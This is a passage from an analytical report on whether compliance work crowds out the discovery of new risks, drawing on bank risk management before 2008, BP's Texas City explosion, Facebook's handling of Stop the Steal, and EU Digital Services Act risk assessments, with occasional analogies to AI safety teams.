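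The supervisors found that some firms had set up their VaR systems to meet minimum regulatory standards, which made the figures less meaningful to their businesses. Another firm saw value in a 95% threshold, which losses should exceed about once a month, because each breach gave managers a reason to ask what had happened. This is the clearest sign in the banking evidence that designing a measure for compliance can make it worse at revealing new problems, although the supervisors did not say how much VaR systems designed this way had contributed to any firm's losses.

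### Eleven firms in the same market

The supervisors compared eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms, using a questionnaire, meetings with senior managers in November 2007 and the firms' results up to the end of that year. The firms had different national supervisors, but they competed in the same markets and worked under broadly similar international capital standards.

Firms that avoided large unexpected losses tended to share information sooner and more widely. At some, managers raised concerns with top executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firm up to a year to sell or hedge its riskiest holdings while that was still cheap. Some of the successful firms asked their consumer-lending staff about rising defaults and used the answers to decide how many mortgage securities to hold. This gave their CDO traders, who otherwise saw mainly prices and ratings,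 information about borrowers falling behind on payments.

These firms were also more sceptical of outside numbers. They hired staff to analyse the mortgages behind a security instead of accepting its rating. After trading dried up, some ordered a desk to sell part of a holding to find out what price it would fetch. They looked at the full size of their positions as well as what remained after hedging.

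Firms with larger losses more often took what the supervisors called a "mechanical" approach, accepting the output of their main risk system without checking it against other tools or expert judgement. Several firms' measures assigned zero net risk to a trade that combined a bond with insurance against its default, because the firms assumed the two prices would keep moving together. At some firms, risk managers had trouble persuading senior executives to take harsher scenarios seriously.

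The firms differed more in how often risk staff dealt with the people running the business than in how independent those staff were. The supervisors did not hear that a lack of independence was the problem at any firm. At the more successful firms, risk staff had independence and authority but also spent considerable time with senior business managers. This complicates the common proposal to protect AI safety staff by separating them from product teams, since separation can also keep them from seeing the first signs of trouble.

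Commercial ambition mattered too. Firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading position. Some firms recognised the growing risks but accepted them. This may have been a failure of judgement, but it had little to do with failing to discover the risks.

The firms with small losses also had risk or compliance departments, so it is hard to blame the large losses on the existence of such a department. The firms differed in how staff used the department and whether executives listened to it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The supervisors relied on their own judgement and on what managers told them after the losses had begun, they did not publish results for each firm, and eleven firms are too few to separate the effect of good risk practices from that of cautious leaders. They also finished their comparison before the worst of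 the crisis in autumn 2008. Their follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), focused on firms' dependence on short-term funding, so a firm that looked well run at the end of 2007 may have had other weaknesses.

### UBS and its invisible holdings

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. It explained the losses in a report to shareholders in April 2008, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed that report's conclusions after a separate investigation.

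About half of the write-downs came from super-senior slices of CDOs, of which UBS held about $50 billion just before the crisis. The bank left these positions out of important internal reports because it treated them as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added almost nothing to its measured risk. Reports to senior managers also omitted positions that the bank regarded as hedged, although one type of hedge covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a position's value. On a $10 billion holding, such a hedge would pay at most $200 million to $400 million, but the managers' overview would omit the whole $10 billion.

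According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS admitted that its dependence on value-at-risk (VaR) had been "inappropriate" and that its VaR figures and stress tests used data from five good years. AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008) adds that UBS's risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the collateralized debt obligation desk, and that the bank's pay structure had encouraged risky deals.

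The bank did enforce many of its limits. Before the crisis, senior managers repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and turned down several deals to finance heavily indebted companies. But most business lines had no cap on the total size of their holdings, so the existing limits did not stop the CDO desk from accumulating securities whose measured risk was close to zero.

People inside UBS had noticed parts of the problem. Its mortgage analysts published evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could suddenly erode the lower slices of a CDO. The committee asked for a detailed study of whether the investment bank was exposed, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The danger was still unfamiliar to UBS because the bank's metrics did not capture it. It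 was less unfamiliar to some competitors, which had begun to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006.

The Swiss commission found no evidence that risk controllers had deliberately ignored risks, but it found that traders pressed them for quick decisions and that they tended to do their checks as quickly and minimally as possible. The board had also set very ambitious growth targets. During the months when UBS could still have reduced its holdings, senior managers were busy closing Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that had failed. That work, rather than a growing compliance burden, drew their attention away from an emerging risk.

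### What bank risk managers thought their job was

In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied the risk departments of seven banks between 2001 and 2010. She wrote detailed case studies of two, which she called Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and did 53 interviews with risk staff at the other five.

She called one group of risk managers quantitative enthusiasts because they tried to measure as many risks as possible and combine the results into a single total. At a bank she called Bank B, which lost heavily in the crisis, the director of risk methodologies said that he had neither made the decisions behind the losses nor suggested better ones, "because it's not my job". He blamed a "failure of creativity" and said the bank had lacked a culture in which people could consider the unlikely. His department measured risks carefully, but nobody expected it to look for risks that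 its measurements left out.

The quantitative sceptics used models too, but relied more on experience and argument. At one of Goethebank's risk committees, members spent 15 to 30 minutes on the numbers and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that nobody could quantify. A senior risk officer at another bank recalled that Eastman Kodak's accounts had shown no sign of its coming bankruptcy until it was too late, but that anyone who thought about digital photography might have stopped lending to it earlier.

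A risk department could be enthusiastic about numbers and still be flexible. During the crisis, the chief risk officer of a bank in the enthusiasts' camp demanded a list of its nine largest positions every morning. He accepted that the figures might be wrong, because checking them properly took months. Mikes set out to explain how risk managers define their work. Her seven banks are too few for a reliable comparison of losses, and her interviewees had good reason to present their own methods favourably.

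Her study was partly a response to Michael Power, who had already warned that auditing changes the work it examines. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) blamed enterprise risk management for part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. He thought it followed the "logic of the audit trail" and kept risks within organisational boundaries, when the real danger came from connections between institutions. In his view, the security it gave was limited at best and illusory at worst. UBS fits this description fairly well. Mikes found, however, that banks with similar structures and techniques used them very differently, so the decline Power described is not inevitable. In *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, Kaplan and Mikes later defended the risk department against critics who thought the crisis had discredited it.

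### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processed petrol components. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, contrary to the start-up procedure. When the liquid had nearly filled the tower, an instrument showed the level below ten feet and falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose stack opened to the air, with no flare to burn it off. A cloud of vapour formed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers close to the drum.

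In its final report, published in March 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had treated a low rate of personal injuries as evidence that the refinery was safe. American employers calculate this rate as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Better gloves and handrails can lower the rate, but a corroded pipe or a broken alarm doesn't affect it until someone gets hurt.

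Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It depends largely on equipment, maintenance and design, and a refinery can neglect it for years before a disaster happens. Three people died in accidents at Texas City in 2004, and the site's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably die there within the next 12 to 18 months. Yet BP had asked for a 25% cut in fixed costs after taking over the refinery in its merger with Amoco, and it asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The board found that cost-cutting and production pressure had damaged process safety.

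At the board's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. It also criticised BP's safety audits for concentrating on whether the legally required management systems existed and paying too little attention to whether they worked. This resembles the complaint that compliance can become a display for auditors.

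The measurement problem resembles the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an employer rewards the task she can measure and gets less effort on the other. But both tasks at Texas City concerned dangers that were well known in the industry. Kaplan and Mikes class a breakdown in a routine process as a preventable risk, which rules are supposed to control. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had required companies to manage process safety since 1992. That year it also cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over a similar drum, but it later withdrew the citation in a settlement. OSHA did not carry out a thorough process-safety inspection there in the years before the explosion. Staff could have prevented the deaths without discovering anything new, by enforcing the start-up procedure, repairing the alarm and moving the trailers.

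BP's next chief executive, Tony Hayward, promised in 2007 to make safety his top priority. Kaplan and Mikes open their article with two of his new rules, which required employees to use lids on coffee cups while walking and banned texting while driving. In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. This example proves little, since nobody has shown that such rules took engineers away from the well.

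### Neglecting a rare risk and missing an unfamiliar one

Managers at Texas City failed to act on a risk that was listed in law and that the refinery's staff had warned about, because they preferred to save money. Replacing the company's safety inspectors with researchers would not have protected it any better. The equivalent at an AI company would be a dangerous capability that its framework already lists. Staff would stop testing for it carefully because it rarely causes an incident, while the number of banned accounts kept rising.

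The super-senior CDOs are better evidence about unfamiliar risks. Everyone knew that borrowers could default, but at UBS and several other firms no metric captured how quickly defaults could destroy a AAA slice. Searching for new risks was valuable here, because some firms looked harder and lost less. They succeeded by questioning ratings, combining information from different departments and acting early, and they did not have to give up rules or models. None of this evidence shows banks moving staff or money from open-ended research to compliance. It therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that measurement can make firms feel safer than they are than to the claim that compliance crowds out discovery.

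### What the later rules changed

Regulators wrote many of the specific lessons into the rules. From 2009 the Basel Committee required banks that used VaR models to calculate an additional VaR from a period of severe market stress, so that a few calm years could no longer determine the result alone. It later replaced VaR in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. In the earlier example, expected shortfall is $10 million, the average of the five worst losses. If the worst day had cost $3 billion, VaR would still be $8 million, but expected shortfall would rise to about $608 million.

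American law also gave risk managers more authority. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large bank holding companies to have a risk committee on the board, and the Federal Reserve later required the biggest to appoint a chief risk officer.

After Texas City, OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published guidance on where to put trailers and, in 2010, a standard set of process-safety indicators. Companies that use the indicators count leaks and demands on safety equipment as well as injuries, so they can notice growing hazards before anyone gets hurt.

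The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests are more ambitious because they assess whether banks could survive a crisis that hasn't happened. But the Fed writes the scenarios, and a bank may prepare for little else. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the tests, and interest-rate risk is one of the oldest dangers in banking.

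## Facebook and the Stop the Steal movement, 2020–2021

On the night of the US presidential election, 3 November 2020, supporters of Donald Trump started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which falsely claimed that his opponents were stealing the election. Facebook removed the group within two days but took no action against most of the early groups that replaced it. On 6 January 2021 an armed mob broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory.

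In March 2021 an internal Facebook task force posted its explanation on the company's message board, and BuzzFeed News published the full text the next month. The task force wrote that an early focus on individual violations had made Facebook miss the harm in the wider network. Staff and software had checked posts and groups one at a time against written rules, and most of the posts broke none of them.

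Much of the other evidence comes from the January 6th Committee's *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by congressional staff who had obtained Facebook's internal documents. According to Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, the committee's final report focused on Trump and left out important context. The draft therefore gives the staff's views, which the committee's members may not have shared.

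### Strikes, thresholds and review queues

Facebook's software estimated how likely each post or comment was to break a written rule, such as the bans on hate speech and on inciting violence. If the estimated likelihood was high enough, the software acted automatically. A group received strikes when its content broke the rules, and Facebook could remove the group after a set number of strikes. Before the election, the company lowered that number from five to three.

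To avoid punishing innocent users, Facebook acted automatically only at 95% precision, meaning that about 95 of every 100 posts it acted on broke the rules. One of its data scientists estimated that at that precision the software caught only about 1% of hate speech. Given 10,000 hateful posts, it would catch about 100 and miss 9,900, and it would also act on about five innocent posts. To catch 1,000 of the hateful posts, Facebook would have had to lower its precision below 25% and act on more than 3,000 innocent posts. The data scientist believed that a group with three strikes might have committed 300 violations.

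Facebook could also demote a post, moving it down users' feeds without deleting it. A post with an estimated 10% chance of being hate speech would drop by 10%. Demotion caught far more hate speech than deletion because it didn't require near-certainty, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, allowed it at full strength only as an emergency measure.

The system had other weaknesses. People in extreme groups seldom reported one another's posts. The software that identified political groups, which Facebook called civic groups, worked poorly on groups less than two or three weeks old. For months in 2020, a technical fault kept groups from receiving strikes for violence and incitement. When engineers fixed it, more than 10,000 groups received strikes and Facebook disabled more than 500.

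Human reviewers worked through queues of flagged content. One queue, HERO-CO, picked out high-risk groups. By December 2020 its reviewers had removed 400 groups whose content had more than a billion views. But Meta acknowledged in its *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook* that moderators working at this scale see less context than specialised teams do.

Facebook had ways to act against a whole network. After Russian operatives used fake accounts to interfere in the 2016 election, it invested heavily in finding networks of people who hid their identities. It also banned organisations it considered dangerous, and in August 2020 it extended this ban to militias and QAnon, a conspiracy movement. But it had no rule for a large movement of real people who used their own names to dispute an election result.

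### From August to the Capitol

In August 2020, staff warned Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for keeping harmful content off Facebook, that harmful political groups were growing faster than the company's systems could handle. According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an internal presentation that month found that 70 of the 100 most active American political groups had broken so many rules that Facebook's software was not supposed to recommend them.

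Staff proposed a team to watch fast-growing groups and warned that it would sometimes have to act on the "spirit of the policy" because the written rules had known gaps. Andy O'Connell, who led product policy, was sceptical, partly because much of the content did not clearly break a written policy. That reasoning is what one would expect if treating safety as enforcement hides unfamiliar risks. But Rosen took the problem seriously, and the company set up a task force on groups and created the HERO-CO queue.

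The Civic Integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, also prepared 63 temporary "break glass" measures. One limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. By mid-October Facebook had stopped recommending political groups to Americans.

The first Stop the Steal group gained more than 360,000 members in about 22 hours. Facebook removed it on 5 November after staff saw hatred and calls for violence in its comments. No rule forbade false claims that an election was illegitimate, so the company relied on the spirit of the policy. For the groups that replaced it, staff had to wait until each one had collected enough strikes for other violations before acting against it. By the end of November there had been 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them.

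Staff also regularly listed the most widely seen posts attacking the election's legitimacy. These posts had tens of millions of views, but staff noted that the tracking was only for "situational awareness", because no policy covered the posts.

In early December Facebook's metrics for violent incitement returned to their pre-election levels, and its security team judged that the protests were losing momentum. The company then withdrew at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures. According to the committee's staff, it dropped the cap on invitations on 16 December, although Michigan Public reported that the cap stayed in place. The lower incitement figures were a weak reason for confidence, because a platform-wide average can fall while a small, tightly connected part of the platform stays dangerous.

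On 5 January, Brian Fishman, who directed Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, was worried enough to ask for a crisis team to be ready the next day. As the attack unfolded, Facebook began to restore many of the measures it had dropped. On 11 January it started removing posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal".

### Mapping the network

The task force first examined who had invited whom. It found that 67% of the people joining Stop the Steal groups had been invited, and that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. Among the top inviters, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. But 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people, and a third of new members had joined without an invitation. The movement had grown through the efforts of a small core as well as many ordinary users acting on their own.

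The researchers then identified the 6,450 users who most actively spread the claim that the election was stolen, and found that 4,025 of them had exchanged messages or interacted with one another's posts. They used the term "information corridor" for the wider network through which the claim spread. People in this corridor produced 33% more hate speech and 31% more incitement than the broader community around the most active users.

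These figures are good evidence that Stop the Steal was a connected movement with unusually violent language. They don't show that the connections made people more violent, since angry people may seek each other out. The researchers also drew their map after the attack, when they knew which slogan to look for.

Some of the harm was visible in individual groups. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reported that nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups. Facebook already banned incitement, so this part of the failure was a failure to enforce a rule against a risk it had already listed. It could also have designated Stop the Steal a "violence-inducing conspiracy network", a category it had created that year to deal with QAnon. Fishman urged the company to move more aggressively against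 the groups, but Facebook did not use the designation.

The task force called the harm that Facebook's rules missed "coordinated authentic harm". Most of the groups' administrators were real people, and each had a right to doubt the result, but together they made hatred and the rejection of a fair election seem normal. This harm was unfamiliar in the sense that no rule covered it, but Facebook's staff already knew how such movements grew. Groups opposed to pandemic lockdowns had grown through mass invitations earlier in 2020, and in an earlier case 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups that spread misinformation about vaccines. Joan Donovan, who studied disinformation at Harvard, said that everybody knew "Stop the Steal or something like it was on its way".

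The researchers who found the pattern worked inside the organisation that enforced Facebook's rules and relied on its tools and records. One of their most effective methods was looking for overlaps between Stop the Steal and the militias and hate groups that Facebook had already mapped. In this respect, enforcement made discovery easier, as it does in the two-task model when γ is negative. But enforcement teams had labelled their cases inconsistently, which made it harder to trace how the movement had changed.

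Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the document was "not a definitive report" but the work of one of many teams. It denied that the findings contradicted Zuckerberg, who had told Congress that the company had made its services "inhospitable to those who might do harm". Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, placed responsibility for the attack on the people who took part. Trump, cable television and other websites had spread the same claims, so nobody can say how much difference Facebook's choices made.

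In an October 2021 memo, Facebook added that it had removed more than 5 billion fake accounts in 2020, along with 265,000 items that broke its rules on voter interference. These totals don't address the task force's criticism, which was about real people whose posts mostly broke no rule.

### The Patriot Party and a new rule

After the attack, some Trump supporters backed a proposed party called the Patriot Party. Founding a party broke none of Facebook's rules, but the company's researchers found links between its promoters and armed groups. Facebook made the party's content harder to share, reduced the visibility of its groups and stopped the users who sent the most invitations from recruiting. It also restricted groups that many users joined just after Facebook closed their old ones. Staff boasted in an internal memo that they had stopped the party's name "before mass adoption", according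 to Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal.

This success is hard to verify because Facebook left no similar movement alone for comparison. The Patriot Party lacked Stop the Steal's famous backers and competed with it for members, so it might have stayed small anyway. Facebook did not eliminate the Patriot Party movement, either. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counted 19 groups and 49 pages that used the movement's imagery, and found members openly recruiting for militias. Larry Glenn, the treasurer of one Patriot Party organisation, complained that Facebook had removed his group even though his colleagues had tried to take down posts that broke the rules.

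In April 2021 some of the same employees tried similar methods on Querdenken, a German movement opposed to pandemic restrictions. They moved its posts lower in people's feeds and blocked many notifications about them. That September Facebook removed a network of Querdenken accounts, pages and groups under a new policy on "coordinated social harm".

Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, explained the policy in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*. It applied to networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break the company's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. It let Facebook act against the core of such a network all at once, without waiting for each group to accumulate its own strikes.

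The policy turned the task force's findings into a rule moderators could enforce, but it didn't cover all of them. It required repeated violations, while the researchers had worried most about movements whose members largely stayed within the rules. A movement like Stop the Steal might still escape it by wording its posts more carefully. Staff then found "social harm" too hard to define objectively, so Facebook renamed the category "Coordinated Violating Networks" and tied it more closely to existing rules.

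Employees faced a similar difficulty with brigading, in which a crowd harasses one person. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), a presentation to an internal policy meeting, reports that staff found no widely accepted way to detect or measure the behaviour through 12 working groups and 97 consultations with outsiders. Staff still recommended rules based on who took part, how they coordinated, what they did and whom they targeted. The penalties ranged from a strike to the removal of a whole network.

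A looser rule against harmful movements would have had its own dangers. People whose posts Facebook had quietly demoted would never find out unless the company announced what it was doing. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, told The Wall Street Journal that "predictive, behavioral censorship seems fraught". In Dawn's *'The big delete'*, the political scientist Simon Hegelich accepted that the Querdenken removals may have been justified but said that Facebook was intervening in German politics during an election. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removals had no legal basis beyond the company's own rules.

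### Why Facebook did not act sooner

Caution about free speech explains part of the delay. The task force recalled that in November 2020 staff could not tell whether they were seeing an organised attack on the election or frightened people saying what they believed. Fishman told the committee's staff that Facebook could not have banned the claim that the election was stolen without silencing a huge part of the American right.

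But Facebook could have slowed the movement without judging anyone's opinions. Kang-Xing Jin, a university friend of Zuckerberg's, had argued since late 2019 for slowing all viral posts, whatever their politics. John Hegeman, who oversaw news feed recommendations, replied that people would then return to Facebook less often.

The cap on invitations was also politically neutral, and the committee's staff found that Facebook lifted it because it hurt the growth of groups. A later internal assessment estimated that lower limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%. The desire for growth explains the decision to lift the cap better than respect for free speech does.

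The committee's staff attributed Facebook's conduct more to fear of Republican politicians than to the pursuit of growth. One department at Facebook both wrote the content rules and managed relations with governments. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who was leaving the company, criticised this arrangement in a December 2020 internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. He wrote that the public policy team often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In July 2020, for example, somebody had vetoed changes to group recommendations because they might bring accusations of bias during the election campaign. He proposed a firewall between those who decide on content and those who deal with politicians. One colleague objected that Facebook was already restricting too much speech, and another feared that following his advice could "hasten our own demise".

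The July veto probably did little to help Stop the Steal. Facebook stopped recommending political groups three months later, before the movement's first group existed, and most members joined through invitations. A firewall might not have been enough. A commenter on the memo pointed out that Twitter already kept the two functions apart, but the committee's staff found that Twitter's leaders also feared a political backlash and rejected a proposed rule against coded calls to violence.

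Facebook was short of reviewers too. The task force wrote that reports of misinformation far exceeded what fact-checkers and reviewers could handle. More reviewers could have found more incitement and brought more groups to three strikes, but they could not have issued strikes for posts that broke no rule.

On 2 December 2020 Rosen announced that he was breaking up Civic Integrity. Heath, a reporter for The Information, wrote that its roughly 300 employees would move to other teams in a larger organisation under Rosen. Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's lessons across the company. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later gave internal documents to the US authorities, thought the breakup had weakened safety work at a critical time. The breakup may have slowed the company's response in December, but it came too late to explain why Facebook had not acted against 278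 Stop the Steal groups in November.

Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, made a complaint that bears more directly on whether enforcing policies displaces the search for new risks. He wrote in January 2021 that Rosen had told the team to focus on implementing policies, not influencing them. After the election, Chakrabarti had proposed a working group to study the flood of posts attacking the result. By his account, Rosen refused because even a study would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

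Chakrabarti was criticising his own manager, so his account may be one-sided, though Fishman could not recall Facebook following up on the proposal before 6 January. If the account is accurate, an executive turned down discovery research when the company most needed it. The executive reportedly said that the findings would create pressure to act, and did not say that enforcement had used up the staff or the money. His reason resembles that of a company that avoids studying its products because a court might later read the findings.

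By the 2022 midterm elections, about 60 people at Meta, formerly Facebook, worked mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. In 2020 the election team had more than 300 people, some of whom now split their time between elections and other projects.

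## Content moderation under EU law and Meta's product reviews

In 2020 Facebook's staff were free to study a movement that broke none of the company's rules, but their managers were not required to act on the findings. Other safety work is compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act governs how platforms moderate content, and a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) governs how Meta reviews new products.

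If enforcement crowds out the search for new risks, the effect should be visible in these two cases, because in each an outside authority imposed a legal duty on a known date. But platforms publish too little about their teams for outsiders to compare research into new risks before and after those dates, so most of the evidence is testimony.

### Reports, audits and systemic risks

When a platform removes a post, the Act generally requires it to tell the user why and to send a record of the decision to a public EU database. Only the smallest companies are exempt. YouTube must supply more than a dozen pieces of information for each comment it removes, according to Keller, and must explain the decision using the database's categories. In 2024 these included gender-based violence but not violence based on sexual orientation. Staff could add an explanation in their own words, but choosing a category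 was quicker.

By October 2024 the database held more than nine billion records, or roughly 20 million for each day since August 2023. A researcher can use them to count how often Discord removed something as a risk to public security, but the records don't include the posts themselves. This makes the database much less useful for spotting a new kind of abuse than its size suggests.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit each year and publish the result with their response. One auditor told Keller that he would not ask whether a platform had chosen the right rule, only what process and data had led to its choice. Auditors do sometimes object to a platform's decisions themselves. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing to verify ages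 across the site (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires these services to look for and assess systemic risks every year, and before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against any risks they find.

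The law names four areas that every assessment must cover:

- illegal content;
- fundamental rights;
- civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Watolla (2026) points out in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that the duty extends beyond this list and covers foreseeable harms as well as actual ones. A company that took the duty literally would have to pay for research to discover risks that aren't on the list.

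Most companies carry out the duty by scoring risks. They rate the probability and severity of each risk, combine the two into an "inherent" rating, and lower it to a "residual" rating after accounting for their safeguards. Pinterest, for example, rated the spread of illegal content as possible (2 out of 4 for probability) and significant (3 out of 4 for severity). That made it a medium risk, which fell to low after Pinterest considered its controls. The method is reasonable for comparing risks, but it only covers risks that someone has already identified.

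Article 40 of the Act also gives outside researchers a right to request data from these services. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* explains that platforms could previously withhold whatever they liked. Universities may therefore do some of the discovery research that the law prompts.

### The factory and its critics

In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, Keller (2022) compared the Act to a factory while legislators were still negotiating it. Facebook and YouTube had already broken moderation into small, standard steps so that thousands of contractors could do it, and the Act would extend this model to much smaller companies. She feared that a system which saw "novel situations only through predefined categories" would stop understanding the people it governed. One of her examples was the Tide Pod Challenge, a dare to bite into laundry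 detergent capsules. The challenge grew out of jokes, and the first moderators to see those jokes had no clear rule to apply.

She thought detailed procedures suited data protection better. Regulators there had decades of experience with the problems, and it is usually clear whether a company should delete someone's personal data.

Two years later, Keller had testimony from moderators. One at a smaller platform said her team spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Another said the new processes left little room for "blue-sky thinking", because even a modest experiment had to go through a slow internal procedure. Keller wrote that compliance had shifted priorities, resources and organisation charts towards the process of making decisions.

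The second moderator's complaint is direct testimony that compliance gets in the way of discovering new risks. But Keller quotes only two unnamed people on the point, gives no staffing figures, and doesn't say what either team had discovered before the Act. Much of the work that she says lost resources is judging individual posts, which is also enforcement. Smaller platforms must also follow the reporting rules but have no duty to assess systemic risks, so the first moderator's company had to do the paperwork without any legal reason to look for new risks.

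Keller also expected regulators to measure the wrong things. Trust and safety staff told her that officials would probably focus on how quickly a platform resolves complaints, since speed is easy to measure. Under that pressure, platforms may favour rules that a moderator can enforce with one click over rules that need several. In the two-task model, the pressure corresponds to a higher reward for the measurable task.

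She did not conclude that the law was a mistake. She argued that companies that host so much of public life should be accountable for how they run it, and that without consistent procedures that outsiders can inspect, they "can only ever check their own homework". She mainly feared that governments would use the system to suppress lawful speech and that small competitors could not afford it. In 2022 she had suggested cheaper checks, such as reviewing random samples of removed posts or letting expert groups challenge decisions.

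### Paperwork or indifference?

Two American law professors, Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, make a broader version of the argument. Citron had advised technology companies on online abuse since the late 2000s, and Waldman had done field research on how such companies turn law into routine. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), they argue that the trust and safety profession is turning into compliance work, although it appears to be collapsing, and that paperwork has replaced the collaborations that once pushed companies towards safer products. They call this way of governing "proceduralist compliance". They write that compliance professionals ask how to satisfy the law when they should ask how to make the platform safer. Both questions could have the same answer, but asking the first encourages clever legal avoidance.

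Dean Jackson, who had investigated social media companies for the January 6th Committee, replied to a draft of the article in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025). He found it strange to associate self-governance with good results in a year when Meta was rolling back its hate-speech rules. He blamed the recent spread of AI spam, non-consensual nudity and violent hate speech on companies' apparent lack of concern for the consequences rather than on a culture of compliance. He added that many of the profession's achievements had depended on social pressure and the threat of regulation. He also noted that Citron and Waldman supported an American bill on intimate images and cyberstalking that would itself require extensive procedures.

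Jackson's main question, which he later raised in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025), was why a legal requirement should be a ceiling on what companies do rather than a floor. Waldman answered that companies don't always do the least they can. He said that lawyers turn a statute into a policy, product managers turn the policy into a plan, and engineers turn the plan into code, and that the meaning changes at each step. He objected that compliance makes safety one department's job, when it needs people throughout the company.

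This fits what bank supervisors saw in 2007, when risk staff at the more successful firms spent a lot of time with the people running the business. But it is a theory of how organisations behave, and Waldman did not compare platforms that had turned safety into compliance with those that hadn't.

The timing of the job losses supports Jackson's view. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, technology companies began large layoffs in late 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, and executives came to treat safety teams as a cost. The Act's main duties did not apply to the largest platforms until August 2023. Companies may have begun preparing earlier, but duties that did not yet apply are unlikely to have been the main cause of cuts that also hit sales staff and engineers.

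Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who is now chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a professional association, joined the same discussion. He said he had little data, but that the layoffs seemed to have fallen fairly evenly across companies, except on Meta's partnership and user research teams. The user research staff ran surveys and focus groups about people's bad experiences. Such surveys can reveal harms that no rule covers, so this is an example of discovery research shrinking. Allen took this as a sign that companies no longer wanted to ask users about those experiences. He did not blame regulation, and in a survey of his institute's members, 84% wanted more of it.

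Citron recalled a case she knew from a podcast by a sociologist who had worked at Facebook. Some years before the Act, his team found that explaining the rules to abusive users could stop the abuse, but executives rejected the idea as too expensive.

### What was new in the risk reports

The published assessments partly show whether the duty to look for systemic risks has led platforms to find new ones. Watolla found that in the first two rounds, social media platforms kept largely to the four areas in the law, which they split into smaller categories such as terrorist content and copyright infringement. The only notable addition she found was Meta's "Deceptive and Misleading" category, which covers the familiar risk of behaviour meant to deceive or defraud users.

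Bernard (2025) observed in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that the reports platforms released in late 2025, except Google's, contained surprisingly little new material on generative AI as a whole. This was despite AI images having become photorealistic that year. The new passages dealt with matters such as sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) and "nudifier" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs.

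Two European advocacy groups, Liberties and EPD, reviewed the same round of reports for risks to elections and public debate in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They complained that platforms mostly blamed "bad actors" and rarely examined how their own ranking systems or payments to creators might cause harm. The groups had hoped to see platforms learn, but saw them consolidate their existing approach, and warned that the current style of enforcement could entrench a compliance-oriented model. They derived their benchmarks from the law themselves, and a company may know more than it publishes. Still, a platform that attributes every harm to outsiders has little reason to study its own product.

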